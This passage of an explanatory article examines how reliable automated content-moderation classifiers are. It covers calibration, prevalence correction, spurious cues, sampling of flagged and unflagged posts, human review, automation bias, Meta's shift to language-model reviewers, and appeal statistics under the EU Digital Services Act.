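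The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 moves every confidence towards 50% without changing any verdict. Hu fitted one constant per model on half of the benchmark items, tested it on the other half, and cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues fitted the constant on one dataset and applied it to others, and WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is not clean, but the likely reason for the gap is that Hu's two halves came from the same sources, and a constant fitted on one kind of text may not work on another.

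Even successful scaling doesn't change how much the classifier relies on a cue. If posts that mention Muslims score too high relative to other posts, they still will afterward. Training that targets the scores directly may help more. *Guarding the Meaning* trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, which also improved the models' calibration.

### Correcting scores when prevalence changes

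A shift that affects only prevalence has an exact remedy. A calibrated score $p$ becomes a new score $p'$ with odds

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

where $\pi$ is the old prevalence and $\pi'$ the new one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and used when 35% are. The odds should rise by a factor of 2.15, so a score of 0.50 becomes 0.68.

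Correcting for the share of comments that are toxic can also greatly lower the probability that a flagged comment is toxic. Perspective's scores are based on a mix in which half the comments are toxic. On a forum where 1% are, a score of 0.80 would correspond to a probability of about 4% if the comments were otherwise similar.

Correcting for prevalence does not help when the link between a cue and violations changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested both kinds of change on requests to a virtual assistant, where the system had to recognise requests outside its scope or decline to decide. When out-of-scope requests became more common, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to the new prevalence restored it to 94%, although the system then decided fewer than half of the cases. When the correct answers to the same requests changed, only newly labelled examples helped. Reweighting could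 not, because the inputs looked the same as before.

The classifier's confidence also won't necessarily drop when its accuracy does, so the platform can't rely on low confidence as a warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites a case in which a small change in the inputs' internal representations destroyed a safety classifier's accuracy while its confidence stayed high.

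### The argument against trusting flags

The case against relying on flags from a brittle classifier has three premises:

1. The classifier relies on a spurious cue.
2. The cue is common among harmless posts where the platform uses the classifier.
3. The classifier's test accuracy does not reveal the problem.

If all three hold, a platform that knows only the test accuracy has no good reason to believe that a particular flagged post breaks the rule.

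Error rates alone can't establish that a classifier relies on a spurious feature. Hartmann and colleagues' swaps support that conclusion for some commercial services and groups, but much less for OpenAI's service, which showed the least bias overall.

A better objection is that relying on the cue doesn't make the classifier's flags worse. The calculation above assumed that 1% of posts break the rule, with or without the cue. If 5% of posts with the cue broke it, a flag on one of them would be right 32% of the time, slightly more often than a flag on a post without the cue. The cue would then be useful, even though it doesn't itself make a post break the rule, and a flag on such a post would justify a moderator's attention just as well as any other flag.

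This objection works for the platform but not for the people who write harmless posts with the cue. The classifier still flags them five times as often as anyone else, and precision does not measure that burden. The 5% figure also has to hold for the posts the platform is judging now. Training data can't establish that, because the way those posts were collected may have created the correlation.

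If a cue appears in one harmless post in 1,000 and makes a false flag five times as likely, posts with that cue would still account for only 0.5% of false flags. A platform could therefore ignore the cue when estimating how far to trust its flags in general. But for a flagged post that contains the cue, the probability of a violation is still 8%. Profanity is common in harmless talk, so a platform could not ignore it for being rare.

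**Test accuracy.** In the example of 10,000 posts, the cue adds 79 false flags and lowers accuracy from 97.9% to 97.1%. Few developers would notice such a small drop, and a classifier that flagged nothing would score 99%. The choice of test posts can hide even larger failures. Majumdar and colleagues found that nearly all the language models they tested flagged over 90% of posts that Bluesky had already moderated. People flagged 2.4% of random posts, but Gemma 3 flagged 55.1% of them when its prompt contained one type of example post. Even if it caught every violation, only 4.4% of its flags would have been right. Gemini 3.5 never flagged more than 6% of the random posts.

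Besides accuracy, a platform can measure precision directly by having people check a random sample of recent flags, without knowing which features the classifier uses. This is the strongest reply to the argument as a whole, and it succeeds for one real system.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled in 2025 and found that 83.7% were unsafe. The sample drew about equally from nine types of label, including three that Bluesky's moderators mostly apply by hand. Precision is about 95% when each label is weighted by how often Bluesky used it. For the automatic "porn" label, by far the most common, all 111 sampled posts were unsafe. Only about 2.7% of random Bluesky posts are violations, but its flags are reliable because the thresholds are so strict that harmless posts almost never reach them.

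The argument therefore shows that test accuracy is the wrong reason to trust flags, not that flags are untrustworthy in general. Measured precision is a much better reason, as long as the platform measures it on recent posts and also separately on posts with any cue it suspects. Precision could average 95% even if most flags were wrong for a small group of posts.

### Grounds for review and grounds for removal

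A flag that is right 8% of the time is a poor reason to delete a post and may be a good reason to read it. The difference comes from the cost of a mistake. Let $h$ be the harm of leaving a violation up, $w$ the harm of removing a harmless post, and $c$ the cost of a review, and suppose for simplicity that reviewers are always right. If the probability of a violation is $p$, the expected costs are

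- $ph$ for leaving the post up,
- $c$ for sending it to a reviewer,
- $(1-p)w$ for removing it without review.

Review is the cheapest choice when

$$\frac{c}{h} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{w}.$$

If wrongly removing a post is as harmful as wrongly leaving one up, and the burden of a review is a twentieth of that harm, the platform should review posts with a 5% to 95% probability of breaking the rules and remove only those above 95%. It should therefore review the flags at 8% and 31%.

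The precision needed for automatic action depends on the action. If a wrongful removal is 100 times as bad as a review, the bar rises to 99%. Even 111 correct flags out of 111 would not show that a label meets it, because that result is compatible with a true precision of about 97%. The bar is lower for milder actions. Bluesky puts a warning on most posts that it labels "sexual" and hides those labelled "porn" from users who have not changed the default setting. If wrongly adding a warning is only four times as bad as a review, 75% is enough.

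Tonneau and colleagues' results for Twitter fit this division. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. For English, the best classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall was 0.11, and for Turkish it was 0.02. Automatic removal would have either deleted large amounts of legitimate speech or missed most of the hate speech.

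The same classifiers ranked tweets usefully. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Since 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, roughly 4.5% of this top group were, about 16 times the overall rate. A reviewer who started there would find far more hate per hour than one who read at random, although more than 95% of the tweets they read would not be hateful.

By the same reasoning, a spurious cue is tolerable if reviewers judge each post for themselves, because it then wastes only some of their time. Hartmann and colleagues warn that moderators may instead trust the software's recommendation too readily. If they do, sending a post for review amounts to removing it, and the higher bar should apply.

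### Why the unflagged posts need sampling too

A sample of flagged posts can't show how many violations the classifier missed. In the example of 10,000 posts, the classifier flagged 367, of which 90 broke the rule, and left 9,633 unflagged. Its recall is 90% if 10 of the unflagged posts are violations, but 45% if 110 are. The flagged posts are the same in both cases, with a precision of 25%, so checking them can't show which case is true. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would contain about one violation in the first case and eleven in the second.

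Singh and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and found 27 unsafe ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six, a recall of 22%. The strict thresholds that made the flags reliable had also helped to lower recall. With so few violations in the sample, the true recall could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%.

A platform that reviews only flagged posts can miss spurious features that lower a post's score, because violations containing them can go unflagged. Hartmann and colleagues examined the hateful texts that the commercial services had missed and found that words such as "lucky" and "health" were among those that had lowered the scores most.

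Random sampling takes a lot of reviewing when violations are rare. At the prevalence Tonneau and colleagues found, reviewers would have to read about 345 tweets to find one hateful one. A platform can instead sample posts with higher scores more heavily, as long as it samples some from every range and weights the results. If it checks one in ten of the unflagged posts with fairly high scores and one in 1,000 of the rest, each violation found among the rest counts as 1,000. Leaving out low scores altogether would miss many violations, since about half of hateful tweets fell outside the top 3.2% of scores.

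Other searches can show why a classifier misses posts, but not how many it misses. For 336 labelled images, Singh and colleagues found the most similar image post that Bluesky had not labelled. Of these posts, 36 were unsafe and passed a reconstruction of Bluesky's automatic rules. In 22 cases, the image classifier had detected something but scored it below the threshold. In the other 14, it gave high scores only to categories that Bluesky's rules don't use. Lower thresholds would help only with the 22 and would also produce more false flags.

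User reports have a similar limitation. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that users choose what to report, so confirmed reports can't be used to estimate the total number of misses. Confirmed reports do set a minimum, though. If moderators confirm 500 reported violations that the classifier left up, it missed at least 500, even if the people who reported them were unrepresentative.

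## How flags are checked, appealed and audited

A platform can check its flags by sending them to people, running a second model, hearing appeals or auditing a random sample. How much a check helps depends on its accuracy and on whether its errors are independent of the classifier's. As before, $V$ stands for a violation and $F$ for a flag. Let $G$ mean that the second check also judges the post a violation. On harmless posts, the errors are independent if

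$$P(G \mid F, \text{not } V) = P(G \mid \text{not } V).$$

The second check is then no more likely to be wrong about a harmless post that the classifier flagged than about any other harmless post.

In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the classifier flagged 90 violations and 277 harmless posts. Suppose a second check catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of harmless posts. If it relies on the same cue as the classifier, it might wrongly flag 40% of those 277 harmless posts, even though its rate across all harmless posts is still 4%.

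| Second check | Violations confirmed | Harmless posts confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 | 11 | 88% |
| Partly shared errors | 81 | 111 | 42% |
| Copy of the classifier | 90 | 277 | 25% |

The first two checks have the same recall and false positive rate, so testing them separately from the classifier would not reveal the difference.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

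Moderators can read only a small share of posts, so a platform has to choose which ones. A common choice is to send the posts with the highest scores. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the posts about which the classifier is least sure. For a toxicity score $p$, they measured uncertainty as

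$$u = p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the score approaches 0 or 1.

They trained versions of BERT on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on the Civil Comments news data. Simulated moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and always gave the right label. If they review a share $\alpha$ of comments, and the classifier was wrong about a share $\text{RE}(\alpha)$ of those, the accuracy of the whole system is

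$$\text{accuracy of the classifier alone} + \alpha \times \text{RE}(\alpha).$$

Standard BERT was 96.3% accurate on the news comments. If people reviewed 5% of the comments and BERT had been wrong about 30% of those, correcting its errors would raise accuracy by 1.5 points to 97.8%.

Choosing comments by uncertainty raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. It also raised the AUC of the combined system by about 0.01, more than any change to the model did on the Wikipedia comments. When moderators could review many comments, choosing by score corrected more mistakes per review, and it took fewer reviews to reach that point on the news comments. Even then, choosing by uncertainty gave the combined system a higher AUC.

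Uncertainty is a poor way to identify mistakes caused by spurious features, because the classifier may be very confident about them. Kivlichan and colleagues give reclaimed words and counter-speech as likely examples. A harmless comment that scores 0.99 because of a reclaimed slur has an uncertainty of 0.01, while a comment that scores 0.60 has an uncertainty of 0.24. A platform will reach the reclaimed slur almost last if it reviews the most uncertain comments first, and immediately if it starts with the highest scores. Neither method will find a threat that scored 0.01. For platforms that remove content only with a moderator's approval, the researchers suggest trying a mixture of high scores and high uncertainty to choose which comments to review.

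BERT's uncertainty also predicted its mistakes less well on the news comments (0.36, where 1 is perfect) than on Wikipedia (0.41). Training with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples and which others have used to reduce bias, improved BERT's AUC on the news comments but widened this gap, with scores of 0.30 on the news comments and 0.38 on Wikipedia.

### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

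A classifier abstains on uncertain cases when it leaves them to people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy on the cases a classifier keeps. They used five datasets of images and text in which a spurious feature was correlated with the label. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five, but its effect on the worst group's accuracy varied.

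When BERT abstained on half of the sentence pairs in MNLI, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more. On CivilComments, where the groups depended on toxicity and on whether a comment mentioned Christianity, accuracy in the worst group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

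This happens because classifiers make unusually many confident mistakes on the groups they judge worst. Suppose a classifier judges 100 comments from each of two groups and abstains when its confidence is low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 80 | 30 |
| Right, unsure | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong, unsure | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong, confident | 2 | 30 |
| Accuracy on all comments | 90% | 60% |
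| Accuracy on the comments it keeps | 98% | 50% |

Sending the unsure cases to perfect reviewers would reduce mistakes in both groups, from 10 to 2 in group A and from 40 to 30 in group B. But group B would then have 15 times as many mistakes as group A, up from four times, and its cases would also take up more of the reviewers' time.

Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappears if the classifier is already about equally accurate across groups. When they used Group DRO, which trains a model on the group with the highest loss, abstaining raised accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels during training, so human review can't replace finding out which groups a classifier treats badly.

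### Reviewers who follow the machine

Both studies leave out the reviewer's own mistakes. A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict may accept it without thinking, a tendency known as automation bias. If the independent check in the first table were a person who half the time accepted the verdict without checking it, that person would confirm 52% of the false flags instead of 4%, and only 37% of confirmed flags would be right.

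A platform can measure how much a classifier's verdict influences reviewers by showing it to some and hiding it from others who judge the same posts. If the first group confirms many more false flags, the verdict is influencing them. Mixing unflagged posts into the queue helps hide the verdict, because reviewers who know that every post was flagged already know what the classifier decided.

Hiding the classifier's verdict from reviewers doesn't make them fully independent of it, because the classifier learned from labels given by similar people. If annotators read ordinary African American English as rude, the classifier will probably flag it, and a reviewer with the same misconception will confirm the flag. Reviewers who know the dialect are a more independent check than a larger number who don't.

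### A second model with the same shortcuts

Checking flags with a second classifier costs less than having a person check them, but the second classifier may have learned the same cues as the first. For example, BERT and RoBERTa both relied on all ten of the patterns that *UNMASK* tested on CivilComments, so neither would be a good check on the other for comments that mention religion or race. A small model trained on a language model's labels is an even weaker check on that language model, because it has learned to copy the language model's mistakes.

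Different models don't always share shortcuts. On sentence pairs, BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa didn't use, so a platform that checks one model's flags with a second model has to measure how often both make the same errors. It can run the second model on posts that people have found were wrongly flagged by the first, then compare the share it flags with its false positive rate on other harmless posts. If the second model flags 40% of the wrongly flagged posts but only 4% of the others, the models share many errors.

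Some of that overlap may come from posts that are hard for any model. Repeating the comparison separately for posts with and without a suspected cue helps show whether the cue is responsible. Agreement between the models can't replace this test, because two models that rely on the same shortcut will agree most reliably where both are wrong.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with language models. By June 2026, these models handled about half of its review requests, according to the *Financial Times*, cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The company aims to automate at least 90% in some categories of violation by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites Axios for the same 50% figure.

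Meta says its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average in its latest tests and found 10% more violations. Employees who spoke to the *Guardian* in November described the change as "a mess". They said the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rule (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that some teams had lost a third to a half of their staff and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

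Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some groups do worse. Suppose 90% of cases are in English and human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language. If the models are wrong in 8% of English cases and 15% of the others, their average is

$$0.9 \times 8\% + 0.1 \times 15\% = 8.7\%,$$

which is 13% below the human rate. Yet users who post in other languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. These are invented rates, and the employees' accounts are not measurements either. Only error rates for each language could settle the dispute.

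The "13% fewer" figure also gives no absolute rate, so it could mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. It doesn't separate wrongful removals from missed violations, or show who decided what counted as a mistake. If the correct answers came from reviewers with the same blind spots as the annotators, the test would count some shared errors as successes.

The average error rate also doesn't show how often appeals repeat the original mistake. If human reviewers err on 10% of cases and a second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, only 1% of cases end with a wrong decision. If a model errs on 8.7% of cases and is also used to decide appeals, nearly all of those mistakes could remain, so it could make fewer initial mistakes than the human reviewers but leave more uncorrected.

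*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March that AI would take a larger part in handling appeals. One couple who teach English online had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for fraud. Their automated appeal failed a week later, and Meta ruled out another review. Meta says its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about, so these cases are not evidence about the accuracy of the new models. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

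### The wrongful restrictions of autumn 2026

Meta's systems also made prominent mistakes during election campaigns. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a day of events that encouraged early voting. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the company first said that posting, sharing or commenting very often can trigger its automated systems. *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) quotes a different explanation from the next day, when Meta said that a tool built on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts, which "resembled automated bot traffic".

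Both explanations concern an account's activity, not the content of its posts. A burst of requests may be a misleading cue for a bot-detection system, but that system is not a content classifier.

In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of restricting the sharing of some of its posts. It also complained that automatic translation had changed a comment calling Lula's opponent Flávio Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" to "future president". Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors had differed between candidates, which it said undermined that explanation. According to Wallace, Meta also blamed its systems for restrictions on a Senate candidate in Florida.

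Nobody has shown that a spurious feature in a content classifier caused any of these restrictions. A mistranslation isn't a moderation flag, and a difference between two candidates' accounts could have many causes. Outsiders can't test Meta's internal systems with paired posts that differ only in a candidate's name. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found in October that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or how the companies test them.

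The measures Meta listed for Brazil's electoral court included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. This review doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence, so it can catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, but it covers only two campaigns.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions, first with the platform and then with a certified independent body. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed almost 50 million (30%), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

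The legal journal eucrim reports that independent bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* dates the figures for these bodies to the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, is based in Dublin and published more detailed results in its *Transparency Report* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) gives newer figures from the same body.

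| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Independent bodies | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 | 74% |

The last two rows cover only cases in which reviewers could see the content. At User Rights, another certified body, the rate was 84.4% of concluded proceedings, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

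None of these percentages is the platforms' error rate, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Let $e$ be the share of all decisions that are wrong, and suppose that people with a wrong decision are $a$ times as likely to appeal as people with a right one. If the appeal reviewers never err, the reversal rate $R$ satisfies

$$\frac{R}{1-R} = a \times \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

A reversal rate of 30% means that 30% of all decisions were wrong if people are equally likely to appeal wrong and correct decisions. If they are twice as likely to appeal wrong ones, the share is 18%, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 4%. The published figures do not include this ratio. Reversals, like confirmed user reports, give only a minimum number of mistakes, which here is almost 50 million if the platforms were right to reverse those decisions.

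A low reversal rate can also mean that appeals repeat the original error. A platform that sent every appeal back to the same classifier would reverse almost nothing, whatever the classifier's error rate. The Act requires platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation. A platform that used its own reversal rate as an indicator could appear more accurate by making its appeals less independent.

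### What the independent bodies can see

Appeal bodies outside the platforms are more independent. Appeals Centre Europe's own staff judge whether a decision followed the platform's published policies, and they also consider human rights. But the centre depends on the platforms to send it the content. In the year to March 2026 it made 10,285 decisions, 7,378 of them for the user by default, mostly because a platform had not supplied the content of a suspended account. Counting these defaults as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, although nobody had checked whether the platform was wrong in those cases.

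Overturn rates also vary by type of case. In the same year, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it could review, 63% of decisions to leave content up and 35% of account suspensions. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. Individuals and organisations choose which posts to dispute, so these rates don't prove that platforms miss hate speech more often than they wrongly remove harmless posts.

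The rise from 59% to 74% is also difficult to interpret. Reported scams made up a growing share of the caseload, and the centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases. Excluding about 1,000 of these cases would lower the rate only from 74% to about 71% for the remaining 4,000, so scams alone explain little of the rise. Platforms may have become less accurate, users may have chosen stronger cases, or platforms may have supplied content for a different mix of disputes.

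A reversal also doesn't show what caused the mistake. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, and the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision. A word in the post might have triggered a classifier, or a human moderator might have misread the post. The reversal figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

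The decisions of out-of-court dispute settlement bodies are not binding. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms had carried out its decisions on harmful content. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions.

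### How large a random audit must be

A random audit avoids the selection problem because neither users nor the classifier's confidence determines which flags reviewers read. The platform draws flags at random and has people label them without seeing the verdict. To estimate precision $P$ to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the number needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times P(1-P)}{0.05^2}.$$

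| True precision | Flags to review per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 90% | 139 |
| 95% | 73 |

A platform doesn't know the precision in advance, so it should plan for about 385 flags in each group. For the eight identities annotated in *WILDS*, that makes 3,080 flags, or fewer if some posts mention several groups. The total grows quickly if the platform also wants separate figures for each language. A group with few flags needs a smaller sample. If it has only 500 flags in the period, 218 are enough.

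A random sample of 385 flags from the whole platform would be too small to check each group. If posts about one group make up 2% of all flags, the sample would contain only about eight from that group. The platform would have to draw about 19,250 flags to get 385 from that group, so it should sample each group separately and weight the results to calculate an overall figure.

Comparing groups requires more data. If precision is near 50% in two groups, estimating the difference between them to within five points takes about 769 flags from each. An audit of 385 flags per group could therefore miss a moderate difference.

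The formula covers only sampling error. Suppose that 8% of flags on posts with some cue are right, and that reviewers mislabel 5% of violations and 5% of harmless posts. The audit will find a precision of about 12%, however many flags the reviewers read. If they also tend to mistake the cue for a violation, the estimate will be even higher, and the audit will hide the problem it was meant to find. The platform could estimate the labeling error by having a second group of reviewers, chosen for their knowledge of the language or dialect, relabel some of the same posts.
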